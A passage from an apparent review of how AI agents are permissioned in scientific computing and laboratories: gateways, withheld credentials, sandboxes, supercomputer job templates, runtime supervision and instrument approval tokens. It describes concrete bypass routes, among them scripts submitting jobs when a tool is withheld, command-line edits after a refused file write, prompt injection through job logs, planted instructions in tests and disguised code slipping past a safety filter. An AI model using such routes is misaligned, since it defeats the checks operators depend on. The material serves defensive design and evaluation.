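The check in `call_tool` rejects calls to tools that were never on the agent's list, or whose permissions an administrator has withdrawn since the agent got the list. It is also the only place where the gateway can check arguments, because they don't exist until the model makes a call. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) adds a rule for gateways that also guess what the user wants. The guess may narrow the fixed permissions but never widen them, so a wrong guess can't reveal a forbidden tool.

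*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Shaw's own system, which can apply one policy in four places: a wrapper in the agent's code, an MCP gateway, a network proxy, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. The gateway, proxy and hook gave the same decision as the wrapper in all 1,865 comparisons where both produced one.

But the hook couldn't process integers of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, so it never checked calls containing them against the policy. The administrator could set the system to refuse calls after such an error. By default, however, the hook only added one to a counter and left the decision to the coding agent's own permission settings. An attacker could exploit this with a single large number, and a 64-bit random seed for a simulation could trigger it by accident.

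Shaw also found that a rule can silently fail to apply. If the gateway can't identify which argument contains a call's destination, the system treats a list of approved destinations as "not applicable" and allows the call. Shaw advises administrators to refuse calls after errors and to confirm that each rule can take effect everywhere they rely on it.

A larger problem is that an agent may have ways to act that bypass the gateway. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. Only one of them is certain to pass through a gateway for remote tool servers. Routing local tool servers through the gateway as well raises the number to three.

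In one test, Toyoda and colleagues combined a gateway with the permission checks built into the agent's own software. This combination checked all seven of the agent's ordinary tool calls but none of its eight other actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections directly. Monitoring in the operating system's kernel could in principle cover at least 13 of the 15 routes by which an agent can act, but the product they tested missed eight of the 15 actions, including all seven tool calls. The tests exercised only four of the routes, so the rest of the analysis is based on studying the designs. An action counted as checked if a control detected it, whether or not the control handled it correctly.

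For the chemistry group, this matters most if the agent can run code. The gateway receives the request to run a Python script but doesn't monitor its actions afterwards, so the operating system and the supercomputer's job scheduler have to limit what the script can do.

Speed is rarely a good reason to do without a gateway. On a single machine, Uppala's gateway took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the tool list, and 99% of requests took less than 4.5 milliseconds. Most of that time went on looking up the tools in a database. Other measurements cover different parts of the work:

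- In *Governed MCP* (2026), comparing an agent's clearance with a tool's level took about one microsecond.
- In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), checking each call against an access list added 0.03 to 0.10 milliseconds to a workflow that took about 2.3.
- In *Cartograph* (2026), a gateway added about 5 milliseconds, or 0.8% of the time for a very simple tool call.
- Shaw's MCP gateway was the slowest, with a median of 91.8 milliseconds per decision, compared with 39.5 for the wrapper in the agent's code. Both figures include evaluating the policy with two separate programs and writing an audit record.

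Uppala estimates that a language model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond, so even an extra 92 milliseconds is a modest delay. It is negligible compared with an hour-long simulation. The tests were small, though, and a gateway that serves a whole institution could slow down when many agents call it at once.

### Withholding credentials

Suppose the chemistry group's agent writes a script that contacts the results server directly, bypassing the gateway. If the script can find a valid access token on the computer, the server has no basis for rejecting the request.

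The solution is to keep the credential where the agent and its scripts can't reach it. The agent sends its request to the gateway, which checks it, adds the credential and passes it on. A script that contacts the server directly has no credential, so the server rejects its request. Only keeping the credential out of the model's context is weaker protection, because the agent's scripts may still be able to read it from a file.

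Millstone, Akidau and colleagues tested a gateway of this kind in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026). The data owner sets the maximum access, and each agent has a separate policy that can only reduce it. The gateway can also narrow a query and remove records or fields from the answer before the agent sees them.

The tests used 71 tasks, four models and simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business systems for tracking work. A trial failed if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or the agent completed a forbidden action. Agents with only prompt instructions failed in 57.6% of trials, and adding the gateway reduced this to 0.2%. The improvement reflects the whole system, including answer filtering, which was an important part.

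The gateway also reduced the share of requests that agents fulfilled, from 79.1% to 60.9%. However, the share of tasks they completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points, because many of the answers given without the gateway had exposed protected data. A laboratory that handles only public data would mostly notice the drop in fulfilled requests, while one with patient records would care more about the increase in safe, useful results.

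Some information still leaked. In four trials, the agent used other information to work out an exact protected value it had never received, then included that value in its final answer. In another trial, it learned something from the number of records left after filtering. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which built the system, and they tested a simplified version of it.

Withholding credentials from an agent fails if the agent can read another copy, perhaps in a configuration file or an environment variable. It also makes the gateway a more attractive target, because one program holds the credentials for many services. Since the gateway acts with its own authority, it can become a confused deputy unless it checks the user's permissions before adding a credential.

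### Refusal by the tool's own service

A rule is strongest when the service that controls the data or equipment enforces it. If the results server blocks the deletion of raw data, the block applies whether the request comes through the gateway, from a script or from a different agent.

Hossain and Mahmud tested a small version of this by putting a check inside the tool that saves changes to the agent's settings, so that the tool refused any forbidden change. In 167 tests with two models, the agents attempted 65 forbidden changes and saved none. That none were saved follows from the code, as it does with Uppala's filter. The 65 attempts are more informative because they show that the agents did trigger the check.

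However, the check covered only one tool. An agent with access to a command line could edit the settings file directly. *Ring-0 by Default*, by Li and colleagues, reports the same weakness in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When the tool for writing files refused a change, the agent could make it through the command line instead. The rule therefore has to be enforced on the file or database itself, not just in one of the tools that can change it.

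A service also has less information about the task than a gateway does. Millstone and colleagues point out that a service can check what a credential allows, but not what this agent should be doing for this task. If the credential covers all of a chemist's projects, the results server can't detect that today's task concerns only one of them. If every agent shares the same account, the server can't even identify whose task it is.

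Many scientific programs have no service that can refuse a request. A typical quantum chemistry code runs for anyone who can start it, so the operating system has to provide the final check. For instruments, a hardware interlock can provide that check.

A sensible arrangement is to put broad, permanent rules in the service and narrower rules for each task at the gateway. For example, the service might block all deletion of raw data, while the gateway limits an agent to the solvents project for its current task. At worst, a mistake in the gateway's rules would then expose another project.

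### The Department of Energy's advice

The US Department of Energy gives similar advice on its *AI Security and Safety* page, a guide for teams in the Genesis Mission, which is a federal program for AI in science.

The department tells teams to keep authorization outside the model. In its view, telling an agent in a prompt never to delete files doesn't count as access control. Something other than the model, such as the operating system, a job scheduler or a gateway, has to refuse the action. It also tells teams to require a person's approval before an agent does any of the following:

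- writes to shared or authoritative data
- deletes or overwrites information
- installs software or changes the computing environment
- submits large or expensive computing jobs
- sends email, posts, publishes or contacts an outside service
- changes permissions or credentials
- controls equipment or changes an operating setpoint

An agent's output also needs approval before anyone uses it for a decision that matters for safety or science. No gateway can enforce that rule, because people can make the decision without another tool call.

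In the chemistry group, the list would cover the reactor, large supercomputer jobs and probably entries in a shared laboratory notebook. It wouldn't clearly cover the synthesis-route program, although the department warns elsewhere on the page that output describing dual-use methods may need special handling. A group with dual-use tools should add them to its own list.

The department says reviewers should see the exact action and its parameters before approving it, and shouldn't approve a vague future action. If people start approving requests without reading them, it recommends tightening the agent's permissions so that fewer requests need approval.

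The department recommends giving each agent its own identity and separate, short-lived credentials with limited scope, instead of a person's full account. Code that the agent writes shouldn't be able to read credential files, the user's home directory or the environment of the program that started it. Before sharing a system, the team should test that it can't call an unauthorized tool, reach another project's data or use a read operation to write data, and repeat the tests after any material change. The page is practical guidance and reports no measurements of how well these steps work.

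### Would better-behaved models be enough?

Some models come close to following instructions perfectly on particular tests, so a prompt might seem good enough. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, a corrected version of an earlier paper, Leong (2026) gave 15 models a prompt that allowed them only to read files and explicitly prohibited deletion. Across 7,500 attempts to make them delete files anyway, the models called the deletion tool 1.76% of the time. Leong classed 14 of the 15 as resistant.

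But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1.76%, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. If the model failed only once in 10,000 attempts, this would fall to 1%, but an institution whose agents face 10,000 such attempts would still have a 63% chance of at least one failure. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Real ones aren't, and a model that resists one wording may resist many similar ones. The calculation still shows why a low average failure rate doesn't guarantee that every attempt will be stopped.

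It is also hard to estimate *p*. In another of Leong's experiments, with a more permissive prompt, the same 14,294 trials gave a failure rate of 1.21%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which deletion calls counted as failures. An administrator would have to measure the rate again for every new model, prompt and set of tools.

Newer models also don't always refuse when a user asks for something forbidden. In a small trial by Hossain and Mahmud, Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved a forbidden setting on 8 of 11 requests when no protection was in place. The user had asked for the change, and nobody had told the model it was forbidden. A more obedient model won't solve this, because a model can't follow a rule that exists only in an administrator's head or in a database it can't access.

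Software checks give the same answer every time to the same request under the same rules. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, build on this by treating the agent as an untrusted component that might attempt anything. Their monitor checks each action from outside the agent, so they don't need to assume anything about how the model reasons.

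The best objection is that software also has faults. Shaw's hook failed every time it received a large enough integer, which is worse than a model that fails 1.76% of the time. A gateway with a mistaken rule will apply it consistently. But an engineer can reproduce such a fault, correct it and add a test so that it doesn't return. Retraining a model or rewriting its prompt makes a failure rarer, but engineers have no comparable way to confirm that it has gone.

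Outside enforcement is therefore still necessary with better models, but these models attempt fewer forbidden calls, so they waste less time on refusals and ask people for fewer approvals. Better models also matter for actions the rules permit. With Leong's external monitor, no files outside the permitted area were removed in 1,350 trials, but files inside it were lost in 31 of 42 trials where a program with valid permission passed on a harmful request.

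## Code interpreters and supercomputers

An enforcement point can block a forbidden tool call, but an agent doesn't need to make that call if it can get the same result by running code. Most scientific software consists of libraries that researchers call from Python or programs they start from a command line. The easiest way to give an agent access to all of it is a code interpreter, but the interpreter can then reach every library, file and credential in its environment, so a list of permitted tools no longer describes what the agent can do.

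### A withheld tool that makes no difference

Suppose the chemistry group has an agent that analyses finished calculations. Its role includes a file reader, a plotting tool and a Python interpreter. The group left out the "submit job" tool because the agent isn't supposed to spend computing time. The interpreter runs under the chemist's own account on the supercomputer's login node, where users prepare their work.

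The chemist asks whether a result would change with a finer grid. The agent has no tool for submitting jobs, so it writes a script:

```
import subprocess
subprocess.run(["sbatch", "finer_grid.sh"])
```

The `sbatch` command submits a job to Slurm, a common scheduler (the program that decides when and where each job runs). Slurm accepts the valid request from the chemist's account. Nobody attacked the agent, and the calculation may be a good idea, but withholding the tool did not stop the job from being submitted.

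If an agent's session *s* includes an interpreter that runs in an environment *E*, then

reach(*s*) = perms(*s*) ∪ reach(*E*)

where reach(*E*) is everything the interpreter's account can do there. The group removed job submission from the first set but not from the second. The Department of Energy tells teams to assume that a coding agent will read or write any file it can find.

Searching the script for the word `sbatch` would catch this version but miss a script that assembles the word from two pieces or calls a Python library that submits jobs itself. A code scanner, such as the one in InstrMCP, is therefore useful only as an extra safeguard.

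Supercomputers add another problem, because researchers often use one account for several projects. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes an agent that has to find out why a job in project A failed. An attacker has planted text in the job's log that leads the agent to read files from project B, and the operating system allows this because the user belongs to both projects. Verifying the user through a service such as Globus doesn't help, since the user is genuine. The agent can't ignore the log, because it contains the evidence about the failure. The paper defines this threat and outlines a planned benchmark for it, but doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

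### What agents on supercomputers are usually granted

Computing centres disagree about how much agents should be allowed to do. NERSC lets users direct coding agents and holds the users responsible for every command. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer, warns that an agent's commands run under the user's personal account. CHTC, a computing centre in Wisconsin, recommends agents for preparing and troubleshooting jobs but not for running the scientific workload directly. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* page has the strictest of these policies. It bars agents from submitting or changing jobs without the user's explicit approval, so an agent can't work through a series of calculations overnight.

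Software that lets agents use supercomputers often adds few restrictions of its own. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, compares 23 systems, 17 of which let agents use supercomputers at least in part. Twelve of the 17 have no fixed rules that check what an agent launches. Three have partial checks, one has a full check that works at a single site, and one was unclear. Many give the agent the user's own access to the scheduler. None of the 23 supervises a job's individual processes while they run.

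Metere works for Enclawed, which makes a competing product, and the comparison's criteria match that product's features. The count is probably still a fair guide, because whether a system checks launches at all is a fairly straightforward question.

Researchers may not test access controls even when their systems support them. In *Hierarchical Server Architecture for Agentic Science*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) describe a system they built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which agents choose a cluster and send work to it. The system supports authentication and authorization, but they left both off in their tests. Their main result is about capability, with agents correctly judging whether a cluster could handle a job 87.71% of the time.

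### Narrow wrappers

A wrapper is a small function that exposes one operation of a library and hides the rest. The chemistry group could offer `single_point_energy(structure, charge, multiplicity)`, which returns an energy and has the method and the number of cores fixed inside it. The wrapper has to run somewhere the agent can't alter, and it limits nothing if the agent also has an interpreter that can call the same library.

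The wrapper's arguments also need care, because if it accepts Python code, extra command-line options or a path to any file, the agent regains much of the power the wrapper was supposed to remove.

ToolRosella automates some of the work of writing wrappers for code repositories. Di and colleagues counted a repository as converted if an agent could correctly call at least three of its functions. By that standard, ToolRosella converted 61.5% of repositories, while engineers with an AI coding assistant converted 90.2% but took more than four times as long. About three quarters of the failures on the first attempt came from missing packages and similar problems with the software environment.

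OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, completed 1.3% of the scientific tasks without the wrappers and 77.9% with them. Di and colleagues tested whether the wrappers worked, but not whether they were safe to expose to agents. Three working functions may also cover only a small part of a large library.

Someone still has to decide which wrappers an agent should have. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), about the GlueX physics experiment at Jefferson Lab, points out that a script doesn't have scientific authority just because it exists. Each workflow open to agents should have a responsible owner, a versioned description of its inputs and outputs, and limits on its parameters. An agent could then request an approved processing run without being able to approve a calibration or delete data.

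### Job templates and dry runs

A supercomputer job also needs a job script, which tells the scheduler how many machines to reserve and for how long. *LARA-HPC* (Dawson, Beal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent controls little of this script. The example template for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, fixes the project account, the queue and a two-hour time limit. The agent chooses only the number of nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine), processes per node and threads per process. A program called remotemanager fills in the template, copies the files, submits the job and collects the results. The agent has no direct access to the scheduler or a command line.

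Before submission, the system does a dry run. BigDFT, the quantum chemistry code in the example, reads the input, sets up the calculation and estimates its memory use, but skips the computationally demanding part. In one case, an agent specified a hydrogen atom with a spin polarization of 2, which is impossible with only one electron. The dry run returned an error message giving the reason.

In another case, the agent had to calculate how strongly a water molecule binds to a titanium dioxide surface, a system of 291 atoms. Dry runs showed that eight nodes would need 6,935 MB per process, above the limit of 6,656 MB, while ten nodes would need 5,473 MB, so the agent recommended ten. Trial and error would have meant waiting in the queue for a job that was bound to fail.

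A dry run catches impossible inputs but not every wrong one. For example, it would probably accept the phenol calculation with the wrong spin multiplicity, because that state is physically possible. The method also requires a simulation code with a good dry-run mode and clear error messages.

Dawson and colleagues found fixed tools too restrictive because each scientific variation needed another tool. LARA-HPC therefore lets the agent write new Python code for the calculation and uses the template only to launch it. This makes the system much more flexible, but the code can again do things unrelated to the calculation, such as copying a private file. The dry run wouldn't catch this, because it only checks whether BigDFT accepts the input. It also executes the Python before anyone has approved it, so it needs a sandbox, which Dawson and colleagues also call for. They haven't yet fully implemented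 the planned review of whether the code answers the user's question. They demonstrated the system on a few examples and didn't report a success rate.

### Free conversation, checked execution

*Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter division between discussion and execution. The model can discuss ideas and suggest plans without restriction, but nothing runs until software has checked the whole workflow against a schema that specifies the permitted steps and inputs.

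Checking the whole workflow catches errors that checking each call separately misses. Suppose an agent plans to load a dataset, train a model on two columns and use the model to design an alloy. Each call may have valid arguments even though one of the columns doesn't exist in that dataset. A workflow check finds the mismatch before the first step runs. The user can change the workflow in ordinary language, for example by asking for a different validation method. The system then changes only that parameter and checks the workflow again.

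Strickland and colleagues had language models rate 20 existing systems from 1 to 5 for flexibility in conversation and for predictable execution. Only two scored at least 3.5 on both, and neither was built specifically for science. The models' scores largely agreed, which shows that the models applied the criteria similarly, but the scores could still be wrong. The system that Strickland and colleagues propose has not been tested in real use.

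Its main drawback is that an agent can run only what someone has put in the registry of tools and workflows. The paper acknowledges that in frontier research the registry may have gaps where flexibility matters most. A valid workflow can still contain a dangerous tool, or arguments that came from a prompt injection.

Other designs let the model make the scientific choices while ordinary software handles the execution. In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026), the model produces only a structured statement of what the user wants, and fixed code builds the workflow from it. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) represents calculations as graphs with defined data types and permitted steps. On six university-level quantum chemistry exercises, it did better than its developers' earlier multi-agent system, cost 80% less in model use and ran 4.5 times faster. Structure may therefore improve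 an agent's work on well-understood calculations, though the comparison didn't isolate the effect of removing free-form code.

### Sandboxes

If the agent has to write its own code, that code can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted files, programs and network access. For the agent in the first example, the sandbox could contain a read-only copy of the finished calculations and an empty folder for results, with no credentials and no connection to the scheduler. The agent could still make any plot, but the `sbatch` script would fail. Deleting only the `sbatch` command wouldn't be enough, because a script could include its own copy or contact the scheduler over the network.

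Ordinary containers, which package a program with the software it needs, often don't provide this isolation. Purdue RCAC's *best practices* warn that the university's clusters give each container write access to the user's home and scratch folders. An agent can therefore delete the user's real files without escaping the container.

Sandboxes can also have gaps. The *coding agents* page from CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, says that Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's file tools or MCP servers. *Security Policy*, written for a sandbox designed for research clusters, accepts open network access because coding agents have to contact their models.

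It is better to keep the agent's control program outside the sandbox, where it can contact the model, and run only the generated code inside, without network access. The Department of Energy considers blocking unexpected outgoing connections one of the most effective ways to stop data theft. This blocking doesn't stop every leak because, as Li notes, an approved request to the model can carry protected data.

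Some agents don't need to be on the cluster. Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC* notes that if an agent runs only on the user's computer, nothing runs on the cluster, but the user's code and data still go to the model's provider.

Files that leave the sandbox need checking too. If an agent writes a job script inside the sandbox and a chemist submits it without reading it, the script runs with the chemist's full permissions. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a neuroimaging platform that combines several controls, including permitted folders, network settings and time limits, and disables direct execution by default.

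### Computing budgets

A sandbox with a processor can still waste it, and a permitted job can be far too large. The group can limit the total by admitting a job only if

used + (cores × hours requested) ≤ budget

Suppose the agent is limited to 500 core-hours a day. It submits a job that reserves 128 cores for three hours, or 384 core-hours, and then submits a second job for one hour on the same number of cores. The total would be 512 core-hours, so the enforcement point rejects the second job.

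The count should go up when a job is submitted, because if the group counted only finished jobs, the agent could submit ten large ones before the first finished. The enforcement point can return unused hours when the job ends.

The Department of Energy also recommends limits on retries, submitted jobs, running time and cost. When an agent reaches a limit, the system should stop it instead of asking the model whether to continue. Operators should also be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, such as by revoking its credential.

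### Supervising a job after it starts

All these checks can be finished before a job begins, but the job may then run for days. During that time, an administrator may withdraw the agent's permission, or an attacker may take over one of the machines. If the checking program ran on the compromised machine, its earlier approval is worth little. Metere's security runtime, published in October 2026, tries to keep control for the job's whole life:

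1. A launch gate reads the agent's command and any job script. It extracts the program, the number of processes and nodes, and the time requested, then compares them with a fixed policy. It refuses any launch it can't fully interpret.
2. Several coordinators, ideally on different machines, keep a shared record of which processes may run. Each permission, or lease, lasts only seconds.
3. A supervisor accompanies every process of a parallel job. It renews the lease by sending regular signed messages, using a key held in a separate hardware device.
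4. If the lease runs out, the supervisor pauses the process. If the device reports tampering, the supervisor kills it.

Metere tested supervision on a molecular dynamics job with 16 processes. It did not measurably change the calculation time, which was about 12.5 seconds, but starting and stopping took longer, so the total rose from 12.6 to 15.3 seconds. The extra time is fixed, so it would add less than 0.1% to an hour-long job.

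The system behaved as intended in all 12 test scenarios, 11 of which were attacks or failures. When Metere shut down two of the four coordinators, all 16 processes paused within about three seconds, and they resumed after the coordinators restarted. In a separate test, Metere disconnected the hardware device, and the supervisors killed every process.

Another experiment used 16 agents running a small open model, Gemma 4. Each had to simulate a fluid and report its pressure. Four also received planted instructions to start a much larger job and to archive the user's home directory. Over five runs, the gate blocked all 24 forbidden launches the agents attempted and allowed all 108 legitimate ones.

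The refusals show that the gate worked as designed, but the planted jobs broke the policy in obvious ways. All 108 permitted launches ran the same program as a single process. Real job scripts vary more, and many use variables that the gate may be unable to interpret, so false denials could be more common in practice. Before enforcing the policy, a laboratory can measure how often they occur by running the gate in a mode that records decisions without blocking anything.

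In the best of three complete runs, only five of the 16 agents reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own simulation's log. Every wrong answer came from a permitted launch. Metere recommends that laboratories fix important input files themselves and recompute results from the program's output.

The guarantees also rest on several assumptions:

- The hardware device keeps its key secret, and no more than one of four coordinators is compromised.
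- The agent can't overwrite the approved programs.
- The job doesn't attack its own supervisor, which by default runs under the same account and which the job could therefore stop.
- Launches pass through the agent's command tool. A Python script that contacts the scheduler some other way is outside the launch gate's scope, so the agent in the first example would still need a sandbox.

All the tests ran on a single computer, and the agent experiment used software keys instead of the hardware device. The results show that close supervision can add little overhead, but the tests did not measure how well it works across hundreds of nodes.

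### Choosing between wrappers, templates and sandboxed code

Removing code execution is the safest choice, but it also limits the agent's abilities the most. In Di and colleagues' tests, two agents with fixed sets of scientific tools completed none of the tasks in fields their tools didn't cover. In a smaller example from Dawson and colleagues, an agent had to change its own workflow to adjust a numerical setting that the existing code didn't expose. Researchers routinely make such changes, and nobody can write a wrapper for every variation in advance.

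For routine work, though, free code adds a lot of risk for little benefit. The choice should depend on how much of the method is known before the agent starts:

| What the agent needs to do | What to give it | Limits to add |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a known calculation with new inputs | Wrapper | Safe ranges for each argument |
| Run a known calculation on a supercomputer | Job template with a dry run | Maximum nodes and time, and a daily budget |
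| Combine known steps in different orders | Checked workflow | Checks on the whole plan |
| Develop a new method or an unusual analysis | Sandboxed code | Copied data, no credentials, no network |
| Run its new code on a supercomputer | Sandboxed code launched through a template | Human review, a small budget and supervision of long jobs |
| Use an instrument or a dual-use tool | Wrapper | Clearance, and no interpreter that can reach the tool |

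A further Department of Energy rule applies when the agent's code needs private data. The workflow shouldn't combine private data, content from outsiders and a way to send information out. The team should drop at least one of these, or separate them with an enforced check or human approval. For example, an agent that analyses patient records could work in a sandbox with no network, while a separate agent without access to the records searches the literature.

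The choice can change as the work becomes routine. The chemistry group might let an agent develop a new analysis in a sandbox, using copies of old results. If people start using the resulting script every week, someone can review it, define which inputs it accepts and turn it into a wrapper. The agent then no longer needs an interpreter for that job.

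## Laboratory instruments

An agent's mistakes can do more harm on laboratory equipment than in a sandbox, where it can rewrite a bad script and try again. Each instrument run takes time and usually some of the sample, and a wrong command can break expensive equipment. Most groups that let agents operate such equipment have built their own permission systems, and several published descriptions of them in 2026.

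### A chromatography campaign in Toronto

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how permissions worked on a real instrument. The University of Toronto group wanted to find the best oxidant for turning *p*-toluidine into an azo dye. Chemists filled 28 wells of a plate by hand, with six oxidant systems at four concentrations each, plus four controls. The agent then had to choose a well, have a liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument analyse it, interpret the result and choose again. LC-MS separates a mixture and measures the masses of the molecules in it.

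The agent couldn't contact the instrument directly. Each request went through four layers of checks:

1. The agent's service, on a laboratory server, checked the arguments and the campaign's limits. It also checked whether a person had switched the agent on or pressed the emergency stop.
2. The record system checked that the sample existed and belonged to a project the user could access.
3. A device service on the instrument's own computer checked that the method was on an approved list, that nobody else was using the instrument and that the queue had room.
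4. After submission, the software polled the instrument to catch runs that had failed to start.

Before the campaign began, a researcher had to approve a card listing the wells, the objective, the method and the maximum number of injections. That one approval covered every injection within those limits. A separate switch controlled whether the agent could act on its own, and the researcher could turn it off at any time. With the switch off, the agent could still fill in an injection form for a person to submit.

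This let the researchers leave the agent alone for long periods. The longest gap between their messages was almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Calls | Where the check ran | What it prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent not switched on | 1 | Agent's service | An injection before a person had enabled the agent |
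| Campaign already exists | 2 | Agent's service | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
| Same call repeated | 3 | Agent's service | An endless loop of resubmissions |
| Well already queued | 3 | Agent's service | Spending the budget twice on one well |
| Instrument in use | 2 | Device service | Two sessions competing for the instrument |
| Queue full | 1 | Device service | More than 20 runs in the queue |

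All 12 refusals in the log came in the first 52 minutes. Only the first was for lack of authority, and the agent responded by posting its request in the project's chat, where the researcher could review it and turn on the switch. The other 11 were operational, and the same checks would be just as useful for a script written by a person. Another refusal came after the researchers had exported the log, when the agent tried to rerun a failed well while somebody was operating the instrument directly.

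The rate of 12 refusals in 465 calls understates how often the calls that mattered were refused, because the total includes calls that read files and extracted peaks, while the instrument performed only 32 injections.

The agent's service enforced the campaign's injection limit, while the device service checked methods, queue space and whether the instrument was free. A request that reached the device service by another route might therefore have bypassed the limit. The agent's service was the only route from the laboratory server to the instrument's computer, which reduces this risk, but checking the limit again at the device would be safer.

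### How the injection limit changed

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the team wrote the new limit directly into the campaign's record, outside the approval workflow.

Nothing went wrong, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But if an agent could write to the record that stores its approved limit, it could raise that limit itself. People also need a proper way to change a limit when plans change, or they will bypass the approval process. A short amendment form could have recorded the old limit, the new one and the person who approved the change.

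The limit also excluded injections made outside the campaign. There were 12 of these, 11 of them before the campaign was approved. A laboratory that is short of sample should attach the limit to the sample or the plate, so that every injection counts, whoever requests it.

Limits can also affect how an agent works. Liu and colleagues replayed the recorded measurements to the agent under different injection limits. The agent never found the best well when allowed one or two injections, but found it in every run that allowed eight or more, typically at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the only run that allowed 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent went through the wells in order and didn't reach the best one until the 21st. This was a single run, but it suggests that a moderately tight limit can make an agent choose more carefully.

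Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical". The checks control which actions reach the instrument but don't test whether an experiment is hazardous. That mattered little here, because chemists had reviewed the agent's proposed reactions and mixed the reagents themselves. If the agent had been directing a robot that mixed reagents, a dangerous combination could have passed every check. The group suggests adding a chemical-safety agent that assesses the hazards before a person approves the limits. Its assessment could help the person decide, but it shouldn't replace their approval because it would come from another model.

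### Tokens for one exact call

A person can approve a whole LC-MS campaign at once because it repeats one familiar action. The trapped-ion experiments of Wang and colleagues use electric fields to hold individual charged atoms, and lasers to cool and measure them. These experiments are harder to approve in advance because the agent writes new control code as it goes.

Every tool call needs an authorization token that is valid only for that call, with those exact contents. Unlike an access token, it shows that a particular action has passed review, not who is asking. For a script, the review works as follows:

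1. The safety filter scans the code for forbidden constructs, such as commands that start other programs.
2. It runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer. The simulator lists every hardware operation the script would perform, such as setting a laser's frequency or an electrode's voltage.
3. The filter compares each operation with limits that the operator has set for that device.
4. If everything is within the limits, the filter issues a token, and the call uses it up.
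5. If a value is too high or too low, the filter blocks the call. If the simulator can't reach a verdict, a person has to decide.

Some actions always need a token from a person, such as switching off the trap's radio-frequency field, which would lose all the ions. A person can issue a reusable token, which stays valid across sessions until it runs out or someone revokes it. The agent also needed a person's token to use a waveform generator, because the simulator doesn't cover that instrument. The agent used the generator to cancel magnetic noise from the power line.

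The agent cannot operate the oxygen valve or the oven that supplies atoms. The filter rejects any script that operates the valve, and the oven has no interface that the agent can use. The oven is probably better protected, because its protection doesn't depend on the filter working.

Wang and colleagues then attacked their filter with 1,932 test scripts and about 250 tests of its other interfaces. They used live control hardware at the University of Maryland, with no ions in the trap. The filter rejected every direct attempt to push a declared device past its limit, including attempts to build up a value gradually in a loop. The team couldn't reuse a token or transfer it to another call. The filter approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts in the test set.

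The tests also found several ways through:

- **Untested branches.** The simulated light detector always reports zero photons. A script could behave well in the simulator, then apply a different voltage when a real detector sees light. The filter catches obvious cases of this but not disguised ones.
- **Disguised code.** The scan missed some forbidden commands written in unusual ways.
- **An unguarded route.** A separate function that scans the folder of experiments can run a file before the filter has reviewed it.
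- **Imperfect simulation.** The simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the device drivers, so the real hardware may do something different.

The filter saves its approvals so that it doesn't have to check the same script twice, but it doesn't recheck approved scripts when the operator tightens a limit. A script that breaks the new limit can therefore still run until the operator cancels its old approval by hand.

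The paper is inconsistent about devices for which the operator has set no limits. In the design description, the filter blocks them and asks a person, but the test results list undeclared channels as passing. Anyone who installs the system should test this before relying on it.

Wang and colleagues plan to replace the list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code. In their data, every disguised script that got through called a device indirectly, and no legitimate calibration script did. A list of permitted forms would have separated the two groups perfectly, though it might reject a legitimate script that does something new.

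### Tokens for approved parameters

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, propose a similar token for laboratory instruments in general. Their Lab Agent Protocol (LAP) has each instrument publish a signed description of its functions, and each function has a safety class:

| Class | Type of operation | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Emergency stop or abort | Nothing further |
| S1 | Routine and reversible | No special approval |
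| S2 | Costly, hard to reverse, or using up an irreplaceable sample | A person's token or a standing policy |
| S3 | Hazardous, such as high voltage or lasers | A token signed by a safety authority, and a report that the instrument's interlocks are in order |

The token contains a cryptographic hash *h* of what the person approved:

*h* = SHA-256(instrument, function, parameters)

The protocol first converts the parameters to standard units and puts them in a fixed order, so that two ways of writing the same request give the same hash. If someone in the chemistry group approves heating a flask to 60 °C and the agent submits 70 °C, the hashes don't match and the reactor rejects the request. Each token also has a serial number that the instrument records, so the agent can't use one approval to heat a second flask.

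The two kinds of token suit different work. The trapped-ion token covers an entire program, and the simulator is needed because a person would struggle to tell from the code what the hardware will do. LAP's token covers a few named parameters that a person can understand at a glance, but it works only for functions that somebody has already defined. LAP therefore fits a heated reactor or an X-ray diffractometer well, but not a physics experiment whose control code changes every day.

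LAP also lets an agent reserve an instrument for a limited time, with a cap on spending. If the agent crashes, the reservation expires and others can use the instrument. An instrument must reject a job if its calibration is out of date.

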